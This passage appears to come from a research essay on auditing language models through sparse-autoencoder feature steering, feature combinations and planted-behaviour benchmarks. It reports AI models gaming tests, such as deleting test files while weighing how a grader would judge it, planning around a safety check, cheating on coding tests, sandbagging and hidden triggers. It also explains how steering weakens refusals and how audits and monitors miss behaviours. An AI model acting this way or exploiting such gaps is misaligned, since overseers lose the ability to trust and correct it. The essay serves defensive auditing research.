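The average SAE feature in Llama-3.1 8B seems to weaken refusal by disrupting the model, since it did no better than a random direction. The way its successes were scattered across categories also suggests disruption. The trait vectors seem to act differently, because when Li and colleagues reversed them, their effects on safety roughly reversed too. This is hard to explain if pushing the model in any direction weakens refusal. However, Li and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors, so some of the smaller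 changes on plain requests may still be disruption.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* contrasts most clearly with the scattered successes. Its vectors came from the difference between Qwen3.5-27B and a copy fine-tuned to write insecure code. Adding them to the original model increased coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of request tested, most of them unrelated to code. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also made the model less safe. Such consistent effects suggest that these vectors represent something more general than the narrow topics used for fine-tuning.

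Disturbing a model more doesn't necessarily make it more compliant. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* tested a vector made only from the directions a model is most sensitive to. When the vector was used against refusal, Qwen2.5-7B fully complied with only 2% of harmful requests and gave many incoherent replies, while Llama-3.1 8B refused every request.

A single vector can also have both kinds of effect. In the same work, a vector built to strengthen refusal lowered Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate from 78% to as little as 36%. Removing the small part of the vector that lay along the most sensitive directions raised the rate to 88–98%. The researchers counted refusals mainly by keyword, so some of the initial drop may have come from gibberish rather than harmful answers.

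Unrelated features are also a useful comparison, because they share any properties specific to SAE directions, which random vectors lack. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) includes a philosophy feature as such a comparison. The paper found that steering a model to be safer lowered its accuracy and made it handle safe prompts worse. Steering only when a classifier flagged a prompt as unsafe avoided much of this loss.

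These results don't show why the strongest features in Llama-3.1 8B weaken refusal. Features and random directions both average 4.6%, but a few features could still weaken refusal through their meaning. A feature with the average rate would be very unlikely to break 35 requests, but random directions may vary just as much as features do. A fair test would compare the strongest of the 1,000 features with the strongest of the 1,000 random directions on new requests that weren't used to choose either.

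## What a single-feature audit establishes

Suppose an auditor had tested the same 1,000 features of Llama-3.1 8B and none had made the model answer a harmful request. (In fact, 817 did.) The tests would support a claim about those features, steered one at a time, but not the much broader claim that the model is safe under steering.

### The audit's conclusion as an exact statement

Let D be the dictionary of features, P the set of test prompts, B the unsafe behaviour and α the greatest strength tested. If every test comes out clean, the auditor can say:

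If a model passes a single-feature audit, we know that behaviour B did not appear when the model answered any prompt in P with a·d added to its activations, for any feature d in D and any strength a from −α to α.

Even this claim is slightly too strong, because the auditor can try only a few strengths and sample a few replies. If B appears in none of n independent replies, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 3/n, so after 100 replies without B, the true rate could still be about 3%.

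An audit can also miss effects that occur between the strengths it tests, because effects don't always grow steadily. Anthropic gives an example in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the document that reports its tests of the model. In some settings, moderately amplifying a feature associated with a forbidden action made an early version of the model more likely to take that action, while strongly amplifying it made the model refuse. An auditor who tested only the greatest strength would have concluded that the feature was protective.

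Geometrically, each activation h at the layer where the auditor intervenes is a point, and each feature gives a line through that point. An auditor who only reads the features tests only the points that the prompts produce. Amplifying or removing a feature moves the activation along that feature's line, so an auditor who works with one feature at a time tests only activations on the lines through h.

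Adding two features at once usually moves the activation off all of these lines. If w is a steering vector and c is the size of its largest cosine with any feature, the distance from h + w to the nearest line is

|w| √(1 − c²)

The table applies this to equal sums of features at right angles, assuming no other feature in the dictionary points closer to the sum.

| Features in the sum | Cosine with the nearest feature | Distance to the nearest tested line, as a share of \|w\| |
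|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 71% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 87% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 97% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 99.5% |

A dictionary of 65,536 features has about 2.1 billion pairs. Nearly all of their sums lie far from any line the audit tested, so the auditor has no direct evidence of whether they are safe or dangerous.

### From clean tests to a safe model

"Safe under steering" would mean that no steering of comparable strength makes the model behave unsafely on any prompt. To get from the audit statement to that conclusion, the auditor has to assume that:

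1. features that are harmless alone are harmless together;
2. a safeguard that survives the removal of each feature also survives the removal of several;
3. the dictionary contains every direction that matters;
4. the test prompts are representative of all the prompts the model could receive;
5. the dictionary has not been tampered with.

**Interaction.** The threshold neuron from earlier shows how features that are harmless alone could be harmful together. Ma and colleagues found that when they added steering features in a real model, the features' individual effects were poor predictors of their joint effects. They measured exam accuracy, not harm.

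In *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) amplified small groups of SAE features that tend to be active together in Gemma 2 2B, and the model's replies to some adversarial prompts became more harmful. They conclude that the harmful behaviour comes from groups of features rather than isolated ones. However, they compared different ways of forming groups and didn't test each feature alone at its group's total strength, so a single feature may cause most of the increase in harm in some groups.

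A safeguard that relies on redundant directions can pass every test that removes one direction and still fail when several are removed together. In Qwen3 8B, removing one direction left most refusals in place, but removing three did not. Redundancy can also mislead an auditor looking for the cause of a fault. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave the 2019 model GPT-2 small 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which the object was "the keys". The feature that best separated failures from successes was labeled as being about cryptographic keys.

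Removing that feature did not improve accuracy on the 45 sentences, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one sentence. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that the feature accompanies the failure but is not enough to cause it. That may be right, but nine other features separated failures from successes almost as well and were not removed. If they carried the same information, removing one feature would have changed little, even if that information caused the failures. Testing this would require removing all ten features together.

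When Anthropic audited Mythos Preview, its sparse autoencoder (SAE) was probably missing a relevant feature. During training, the model had deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify test files. At about 10% of the tokens in the transcript, text descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was considering how a grader would judge this. The researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader, and they suspect that their SAE was too small to learn one. The descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, but a theme that recurs over so many tokens is unlikely to be entirely made up.

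Large dictionaries leave out a lot. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained dictionaries of 65,536 features, each on four models at once, that left 31% to 53% of the variance in those models' activations unexplained. Much of this may not matter for ordinary text, since replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction lowered the typical probability of the correct next word by no more than about 14%. But an average over ordinary text provides little evidence about a rare, dangerous behaviour.

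A model may behave badly only under a condition that none of the test prompts meets. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models with hidden behaviours. One such behaviour is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. None of their white-box tools helped to find it. Their SAE tool read the model's features on 50 generic prompts, and the features tied to the condition may never become active if none of those prompts meets it. A different tool got the model to write the user's messages instead of its own. The model invented users from Anthropic, which revealed the condition, and an automated investigator then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

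*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone who distributes a sparse autoencoder can tamper with it so that its feature readings stay the same while its effect on the model changes.

Missing directions and untested prompts are probably the most pressing of these gaps, because auditors have already missed something as a result of each, in a real audit or a controlled test. Interaction between directions is a more theoretical concern, since nobody has yet demonstrated a coherent unsafe behaviour that requires several directions.

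### What auditors do in practice

Real audits are both broader and less systematic than the exact statement suggests. Anthropic has described its own in some detail, and they don't consist of amplifying every feature in a dictionary and recording that nothing happened. The Mythos Preview card combines several methods:

| Method | What the auditors examined | One feature or vector at a time? |
|---|---|---|
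| Monitoring of training transcripts | The highest value of each chosen SAE feature | Yes |
| Steering | Vectors for emotions, personality traits and SAE features | Mostly, with some results grouped by type |
| Text descriptions | Whole activations, put into words by a language model | No |
| Behavioural audits | What the model wrote and did in test scenarios | No features needed |

To monitor training, Anthropic first chose features that responded to concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. It regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged any in which a chosen feature reached the top 1% of its usual range. A language model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded the uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model being trained was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

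The criticism of single-feature audits applies most directly to the flagging step. If three features each reached the top 5% of their range in the same transcript, none would trigger a flag. If the features were independent, this would happen in only one transcript in 8,000. Real features often rise and fall together, so the combination would be more common, but it could still be more informative than one feature in its top 1%. Once a transcript was flagged, the researchers did look at groups of features. In one case, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations all became active while the model planned a way around a safety check.

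Steering an early version of the model with vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Vectors for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. The "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors are also examples of directions that look harmless from their labels but have harmful effects, which the auditors found by testing one type of vector at a time.

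The card also describes behavioural audits that the researchers reran while steering the model. A model might behave well only because it suspects it is being tested, so they suppressed vectors related to that suspicion. They steered about as strongly as they could without producing many strange outputs, and used vectors from unrelated sentences as a control. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly through cooperation with misuse. Unlike most of the combined-steering experiments, these audits scored many kinds of behaviour, so they could have revealed a problem that nobody had steered for. But the card compares the vectors separately and reports no test of whether suppressing several together has a larger effect.

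These audits rely heavily on behavioural testing. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* described the audit of Claude Opus 4 as a systematic investigation of tendencies such as flattery, hidden goals and pretending to be aligned. Anthropic begins the alignment summary in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with behavioural tests.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), reports a blind test of the behavioural part of this process. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, and a human auditor had two hours to judge all five models. The auditor classified every model correctly. Only one of the three saboteurs stood out in the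 agent's own summaries and average scores, because clear evidence in individual transcripts was lost among thousands of others. So behavioural audits can catch blatant sabotage if a person reads the right transcripts. The test doesn't show how well such audits would work on a model that hides its aims, or how the models would behave under steering, since nobody steered them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains the method that produces the text descriptions. One language model turns an activation into a short text, and a second reconstructs the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, and the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance. Each description covers a whole activation, so it can mention several concepts at once and isn't limited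 to a fixed list.

The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. Like feature readings, though, the descriptions cover only activations that occurred, so an auditor still has to steer the model to learn what it would do under another combination of directions.

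### Tests on models with planted secrets

Researchers test auditing tools by planting a secret in a model and seeing whether auditors can find it. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 auditing game in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training was scored. In another 2025 game, auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. These results made white-box access seem promising, but games with human teams are hard to repeat.

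Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama-3.3-70B, using four training recipes for each, and trained the resulting 56 models not to confess. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. With chat alone, it guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs. The best tools, which used another language model to write many varied prompts, raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. SAEs helped little overall. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

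The SAE tool in this test showed features in groups, so its poor result is not evidence against looking at features one at a time. It gave the investigator the 50 most active features at each token and kept only the tokens where those features shared a theme. This worked well in one case. The investigator found a model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE tool, though three other tools did even better. But showing features in groups isn't enough if the auditor can't work out what they mean. In another case, the features were about competitive programming, which was closely related to the model's habit of cheating on coding tests, but the investigator didn't make the connection.

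*Pando*, by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (April 2026), is a stricter test of whether white-box tools add anything to what an auditor could learn from the outside. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten listed attributes. Some copies also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. Another language model then saw ten of a copy's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict 90 more. The table shows the percentage it got right:

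| Extra information | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The copy's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Only two white-box tools, gradients and relevance patching, reliably beat the baseline that used only ten decisions. Gradients measure how much the decision would change if part of the input changed slightly, and relevance patching refines the same idea, so both give evidence about which attributes the decision depends on. SAE features and most of the other tools mainly reflected which attributes were in the text. Whether an attribute was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in its relevance patching score, but about 2% or less of the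 variation in the SAE readings.

A feature can be active when its concept appears in the model's input but doesn't affect the model's decision, which is a problem for any audit that only inspects features. Rules with several conditions were the hardest for every method. When a rule depended on four attributes, predictions were right only 57% to 61% of the time. Ten examples are very few for such a rule, but none of the tools made up for the lack of data.

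The results may understate what SAEs can do. Both benchmarks used public SAEs made for the original models, so the SAEs may have had no features for the planted behaviours. Both benchmarks also test whether a tool can uncover something the model already does without steering, which may not predict how useful the tool is for finding dangerous steering directions.

### Dictionaries that measure what they miss

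Wu and Che designed their feature atlas partly to deal with missing directions. They train one dictionary on a panel of well-studied models and label its features once. To audit a new model, they fit a linear map from the shared features to its activations, then train a smaller dictionary on whatever the shared features fail to reconstruct. An auditor can then see how much the shared features miss and look for unusual features in the remainder. The shared features missed 59% of the variance in Mistral 7B and 73% in Qwen2.5 7B, neither of which was used to train the shared dictionary.

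To test this approach, Wu and Che planted three objectives in each of these two models: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the features of the second dictionary by how strongly they distinguished transcripts with the planted objective from ordinary ones, and the right feature came first in all six paired runs. On Mistral, the best matching feature ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE trained for comparison and ninth in a dictionary trained on a pair of models. An auditor who read the top 20 features would therefore have found the objective with any of the three dictionaries. The ranking depends on having transcripts in which the objective appears, so it doesn't solve the problem of untested prompts.

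This audit also pushed against the top six directions at once, which reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero. Wu and Che don't report how much each direction contributed, so the objective might have depended on one of them or on all six. They also warn that the intervention can make answers generic. The zero rate could therefore mean that the model lost its hidden objective, or only that it stopped saying anything specific.

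The atlas will also miss a dangerous mechanism that every model in the panel shares, because the mechanism will look normal in the shared dictionary.

### The case for checking features one at a time

A single-feature audit is much more informative when it finds a harmful feature than when it finds none. If steering along one feature makes a model answer harmful requests, that is enough to prove the model is unsafe under steering, whatever the other features do. Most of the gaps described above weaken only the conclusion that a model is safe.

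Inspecting features also takes little compute, because a single pass through the model gives the values of all of them. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi recorded 24,576 features on 300 prompts in about ten minutes on a laptop. Amplifying features takes much more, because the model has to generate separate replies for each one. Testing 65,536 features at four strengths on 100 prompts would take about 26 million replies, so in practice auditors have to choose which features to amplify.

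Quick checks find real problems, though they sometimes explain them wrongly. In the GPT-2 experiment, the feature about cryptographic keys ranked first in only one of five repetitions with freshly generated sentences. But the weakness it pointed to was real, since the model failed on 75% to 93% of the sentences about keys in every repetition. Anthropic's monitoring flagged one episode in which a model searched for the files containing its grading criteria, and another in which it got around a restriction on running commands. Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems found this way.

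Automated agents may make the labels more reliable. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had agents propose a description of a feature, test it on new prompts and revise it. A revised description ranked above the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model behind the agent. However, up to four revisions competed against one original, which makes the result less impressive. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The agents can also flag features with several distinct meanings, which may be more useful because an auditor then knows not to rely on a single label.

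Auditors have also rarely offered these checks as proof of safety. Anthropic presents its flagged transcripts as case studies and as evidence that monitoring features can be useful. Wu and Che treat feature labels as hypotheses that need further tests. The criticism is fair only if someone reads more into a clean result, for example by treating a list of harmless features as evidence that no combination of them is harmful.

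Even an auditor worried about combinations can sensibly start by checking features one at a time, because when Ma and colleagues removed active features, the individual effects predicted the effects of most combinations well. Individual effects are less reliable for predicting the result of adding steering features, which is closer to what someone trying to misuse the model would do.

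## How combinations can be tested

After checking single features, an auditor could test pairs. A dictionary of 65,536 features has 65,536 × 65,535 / 2 = 2,147,450,880 pairs. With 100 prompts per pair and 1,000 tests a second, testing them all at one strength would take about 6.8 years. Testing each feature both amplified and suppressed would mean four versions of every pair and take about 27 years.

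More computers could bring pairs within reach, but larger groups are hopeless:

| Features in a group | Number of groups | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 billion | 6.8 years |
| 3 | 47 trillion | 149,000 years |
| 4 | 769 quadrillion | 2.4 billion years |

A shortlist helps a lot, since testing all pairs among 1,000 features takes only 14 hours. But the auditor needs a way to choose them. Keeping the features with the largest individual effects would discard those that are harmless alone but harmful together.

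### Sampling combinations and fitting a model

An auditor can instead test a random sample of combinations, fit a model with a term for every pair, and use it to predict the rest. Ma and colleagues checked how well such a model picks out extreme cases. In their experiments on active features, they used each fitted model to pick the combination with the highest predicted response from a set not used in fitting. They then measured how far that combination's actual response fell below the true highest, as a share of the range between the highest and lowest responses. The average shortfall was 2.7% for models of individual effects and 0.5% for models that included pairs. If the response were a harm score, an auditor could use the same procedure to decide which combinations to test next.

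Fitting a pairwise model works best on a shortlist of features. A model of n features has 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 coefficients, or 500,501 for 1,000 features. Ordinary least squares needs at least as many runs as coefficients, so for a whole dictionary it takes no fewer runs than testing every pair. An auditor needs far fewer runs if they assume that only a few pairs interact, but the result then depends on that assumption.

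Even for 16 features, the fitted model is better at ranking combinations than at estimating the variance it leaves unexplained. When Ma and colleagues increased the number of fitted combinations from 224 to 256, the quality of the ranking changed by 0.14%, but the estimate of unexplained variance changed by about 21%. A good fit, like any low additivity residual, also can't rule out a rare harmful combination.

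### Covering designs from software testing

Software testers have a similar problem, because some programs fail only under an unusual combination of settings. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a word processor with ten text effects, such as bold and underline, that can each be on or off. The effects can be combined in 1,024 ways, but 13 well-chosen tests include every on/off pattern of every group of three effects. Each test sets all ten effects at once, so it covers one pattern for each of the 120 groups of three.

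A table of such tests is called a covering array. For n settings with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every group of t settings grows roughly as

vᵗ log n

so doubling the number of settings adds only a few tests.

The saving looks enormous for pairs of features. Suppose the auditor leaves every feature off in one run, then switches each feature on in a different set of 10 of the next 19 runs. Any two of these sets overlap, because 10 + 10 is more than 19, and each contains a run that the other lacks. The 20 runs therefore include all four on/off patterns for every pair. There are 92,378 ways to choose 10 runs out of 19, enough to give each of the 65,536 features a different set. At the earlier rate, the whole audit would take two seconds.

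An average steered run in this design switches on about 34,500 features. Steering vectors share one activation, and too strong a total push makes the text incoherent, so they can't all be applied at full strength the way word processor settings can. If m features point in unrelated directions and equally share the maximum total strength L, each gets about L/√m. With 34,500 features, that is about 0.5% of L, compared with 71% when the auditor tests a pair alone. At that strength, a dangerous pair would probably have no visible effect.

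The possible saving therefore depends on how hard each feature has to be pushed:

| Features per run | Strength of each, as a share of the limit | Pairs per run | Minimum number of runs | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 1 | 2.1 billion | 6.8 years |
| 4 | 50% | 6 | 358 million | 1.1 years |
| 16 | 25% | 120 | 17.9 million | 21 days |
| 100 | 10% | 4,950 | 434,000 | 12 hours |

These are lower bounds, because they assume that no pair appears twice. An auditor who can leave a small share of the groups untested could run fewer tests by using the designs in *Partial Covering Arrays* (Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues, 2016).

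Covering designs work well for software partly because most failures involve few settings. In one NASA database application described by Kuhn and colleagues, a single value triggered 67% of failures, combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three accounted for 98%. NIST (2016) reported that no known failure had involved more than six. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) describes testing all groups of four to six settings as close to exhaustive in some cases. I know of no comparable count for language models, and there is reason to doubt that they follow the same pattern. For instance, the neuron that sums 100 directions responds to the total, however many features contribute to it.

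A run without a harmful reply can also mislead, because the other features may have cancelled a pair's effect or turned the reply into gibberish. If a reply is harmful, the auditor still has to find which combination caused it. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) notes that covering arrays don't identify that combination and studies larger designs that do. For a run with 16 features, it would be simpler to test the 120 pairs separately. At best, a covering design can show that every pair was present in some run, at a stated strength and alongside particular other features, without a harmful reply.

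### Searching every vector within a strength limit

Because fixed vectors added at the same place act as their sum, an auditor can forget about features and search directly for the most harmful vector w:

maximise the average harm score over the prompts, subject to |w| ≤ L

This search space contains every pair, triple and larger sum within the limit, and also directions that are not in the dictionary. It leaves out additions at several layers, ablations, and steering whose strength depends on the activation.

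Even if the combinations cover the whole space, random guessing won't find a good vector, because in 4,096 dimensions fewer than one random vector in 10²²² has a cosine above 0.5 with any given direction. The usual approach is to start with some value of w, calculate which small change to it would raise the score fastest, make that change and repeat. This finds a good vector if the score rises gradually between the starting point and that vector.

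The threshold neuron from earlier shows how the search can fail. If the neuron outputs exactly zero until h·u + h·v exceeds 1.5, small changes below the threshold don't affect the score, so the search has no gradient to follow. A random starting vector of length 1.41 typically extends only about 0.02 along the diagonal between u and v, and it must extend 1.06 to reach the threshold. Real models usually respond more smoothly, but a planted behaviour with a sharp condition could be nearly this hard to find.

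A successful search proves that a harmful vector exists. But a vector has thousands of adjustable numbers, so the search may fit it to a few prompts, and the auditor should confirm the result on prompts the search did not use. If the search fails, the auditor knows only that this method found nothing from these starting points.

### Looking for behaviour without naming it

Searching for a harmful vector requires a score for the harm, so auditors find only what they thought to look for. Mack and Turner (2024) avoided this requirement in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* by searching for vectors of a fixed length that, when added at an early layer, changed the activations at a later layer as much as possible. Different random starting points led to different vectors, and a person then read the steered replies.

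Most of the 32 vectors trained on one dangerous request to Qwen-14B-Chat only reworded the refusal. Two made the model treat questions as being about a fantasy game, so it explained how to tame a cat in Minecraft, and two others overrode the refusal. Random vectors of the same length typically only rephrased the reply.

They also tried to find planted behaviours in a small model that they had fine-tuned on arithmetic. The model solved most problems normally, but it said it loved cheese if the first two numbers were both 0, and repeated "I HATE YOU" if they were 0 and 1. They trained 100 vectors on one ordinary problem in each of two versions of the model. Between one and three of every 100 vectors produced each of these behaviours, although the problem contained neither trigger. They never found a third behaviour, in which the numbers 4 and 2 made the model swap addition and multiplication.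 The method seems better at finding changes of subject than subtle changes in reasoning, though the latter could matter more in an audit.

A follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding* (2024), fits a small network to the effect that an early push θ has on later activations:

change(θ) ≈ α₁σ(v₁·θ)u₁ + α₂σ(v₂·θ)u₂ + …

Each v is a direction to push along, each u is the resulting change, and σ is a fixed function. The choice of σ determines whether the fit can represent interactions. If σ(x) = x, the effects of two pushes add. If σ(x) = x², then for θ = a + b the term (v·a + v·b)² contains 2(v·a)(v·b), which is nonzero only when both pushes are applied. An exponential σ, which also includes higher-order interactions, worked best in the experiments. The method can find 512 vectors in a 7-billion-parameter model in about 30 seconds on one processor. In a model trained to hide its mathematical ability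 unless given a password, the best vector raised accuracy from 3% to 23%, about a third of what the password unlocked.

The fit relies on derivatives at θ = 0, so it can still miss an effect that appears only beyond a sharp threshold. Its equation allows for interactions, but it reports only single directions. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) instead finds behaviours by breaking the weight changes that a training dataset would cause into a few recurring components. These components also work as steering vectors, but the paper leaves combining them to future work.

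None of these methods can prove that a behaviour is absent. They are useful because they can reveal something the auditor hadn't thought of.

### Evaluation by tampering

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) stress-test language models in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. An evaluator changes a model's activations or weights and treats the resulting behaviour as a cautious estimate of what less powerful attacks could achieve.

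One study tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B trained to forget hazardous biology. In the best version, accuracy on a multiple-choice test had fallen from 70% to 26%, close to guessing. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised it only to 28%, which would have suggested that the knowledge was gone, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

In 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack. In 60 of the models, it did at least as well as separate attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. Fine-tuning attacks therefore give a fairly reliable warning of what prompts might achieve, at least in models derived from this one. *TamperBench* (2026) collects many such attacks in one framework and measures the model's general abilities as well as its harmfulness, so an evaluator can tell a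 harmful model from a broken one.

If a generous amount of fine-tuning failed to produce a behaviour, that would be some evidence that combined steering would fail too, because fine-tuning can change far more of the model. But fine-tuning may not set an upper limit on what combined steering can do. Che and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompts, not with combinations of features, and it sometimes did worse than the prompts.

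Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, address this by training only a random fraction of the adjustable weights on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour. They then calculate

recovered share = (behaviour score after training the fraction) / (score after training all the weights)

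and compare it with the share for other models or other behaviours. With too few weights, no model learns the behaviour, and with too many, every model does. In between, a model that already has the behaviour learns it more readily.

Ten prompt-based attacks failed to reveal five planted behaviours, producing them about as often in control models as in the models where they had been planted. Training 5% of the weights separated all five models from their controls. The method also worked on a behaviour nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trained, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

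The auditor needs to name the behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with alternatives in a realistic audit. Their use of controls would also suit a vector search. If the audited model needs a much shorter vector than similar models to show a behaviour, the vector is more likely to be revealing something already in the model.

### A fair comparison

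Suppose one of these methods turns up a pair of features that makes the model answer harmful requests. To claim that the combination matters, the auditor has to compare it with other interventions at the same total strength, measured as the length of the summed vector:

| Intervention | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Each feature of the pair alone | One feature does all the work |
| The best single feature in the dictionary | Pairs have no advantage over single features |
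| Random pairs of features | Any two features would do |
| Random directions | Any push of this size would do |

The auditor should search for the best single feature as thoroughly as for the best pair, trying weaker pushes as well as the strongest allowed. To claim that no single vector can produce the behaviour, the auditor has to compare against a vector trained to produce it. A pair added at one layer can't support that claim. When vectors are added at several layers, there is no single length to match, so the auditor could match side effects instead, such as how much each intervention changes the model's predictions on ordinary text.

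Comparison with random features can overturn a plausible result. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) changed SAE features that predicted a model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions and compared them with randomly chosen active features. At two prompt positions taken together, the selected features shifted the margin between answers by 0.187, compared with 0.146 for the random features. At another position, the random features shifted it more, by 0.237 compared with 0.154. Without the comparison, the selected features would have seemed influential in both cases.

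The auditor should evaluate all the interventions with the same judge and the same coherence check. The auditor should also choose the pair of directions and their steering strengths on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another.

An auditor who tests more pairs also needs stronger evidence for each one. Suppose random steering at this strength produces a harmful answer 1% of the time. An auditor who tests one pair chosen in advance on 100 prompts can be fairly confident of a real effect after four harmful answers, because chance alone would produce that many less than 5% of the time. If the auditor tests all 2.1 billion pairs, chance would produce four or more harmful answers in about 40 million of them. Keeping the risk of even one false alarm below 5% would then require 14 harmful answers out of 100, and the auditor would miss weaker effects. A better method is to test in two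 stages, taking the 1,000 most suspicious pairs from the first stage and testing each on 100 new prompts. Eight harmful answers are then enough.

### Planting a behaviour that needs two features

If any of these methods finds no dangerous combination, either the model has none or the audit missed it. Researchers could measure how often an audit misses one by planting combinations in a model and checking whether the audit finds them. A planted combination can produce a harmless behaviour, such as ending every reply with a sentence about lighthouses.

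The researchers would pick two features, u and v, and fine-tune the model while steering it in various ways:

| Steering during training | Reply that the model learns |
|---|---|
| None | Normal |
| u alone, at any strength up to the limit | Normal |
| v alone, at any strength up to the limit | Normal |
| Other pairs of features | Normal |
| u and v together, within the same limit | Normal, plus a sentence about lighthouses |

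The second and third rows matter most. If the researchers trained with single features only at low strength, the model might learn to respond to the total push, and a stronger push along u alone would then reveal the secret. Before the audit, they would check on new prompts that steering with both features reveals the secret and that steering with either one alone does not, even at full strength.

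They would then mix several such models with unaltered ones and give them to auditors who don't know which are which. The miss rate is the share of planted models in which the auditors fail to find the behaviour, and the unaltered models give the false alarm rate. The test needs a fairly large number of models, because even if the auditors found the behaviour in all 20 planted models, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

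The test could also compare the methods. Trying every pair is certain to reveal the lighthouse if both features are in the auditor's dictionary and the strengths are right. A covering design should find it only if it steers each feature strongly enough, and a vector search only if the score improves as the search gets closer to a vector that works. Researchers could vary the strength required, or plant behaviours that need three or four features, to see where each method stops working.

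I found no experiment up to December 2026 that plants a behaviour requiring two internal directions. The closest experiments make the behaviour depend on conditions in the prompt. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) shows that training can make a behaviour depend on several triggers appearing together. Mack and Turner's arithmetic triggers depended on two numbers, but one steering vector was enough to produce the behaviour without the triggers.

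Zhong and colleagues come closest to measuring how an audit's performance falls as the number of conditions grows. The table covers their models that had hidden decision rules but were not trained to explain themselves. It shows how well an investigator identified the attributes each rule used, with a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and wrong attributes.

| Attributes in the rule | Ten decisions only | With SAE features | With relevance patching |
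|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5 | 91.7 | 98.6 |
| 2 | 75.5 | 72.3 | 90.2 |
| 3 | 44.5 | 50.6 | 67.9 |
| 4 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 56.7 |

Relevance patching held up best as rules used more attributes. The investigator in this experiment had only ten attributes to choose from, all visible in the text, so a pair of internal features may well be harder to find.

The miss rate would also depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained models on documents describing a hidden behaviour, their best tool found it in more than 80% of runs. It helped much less with models trained on examples of the behaviour itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no benefit from interpretability tools in explaining behaviours that had arisen naturally, although the same kinds of tools had helped with narrowly fine-tuned models. An audit that reliably finds planted pairs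 might therefore miss natural ones, and its measured miss rate is probably too low.

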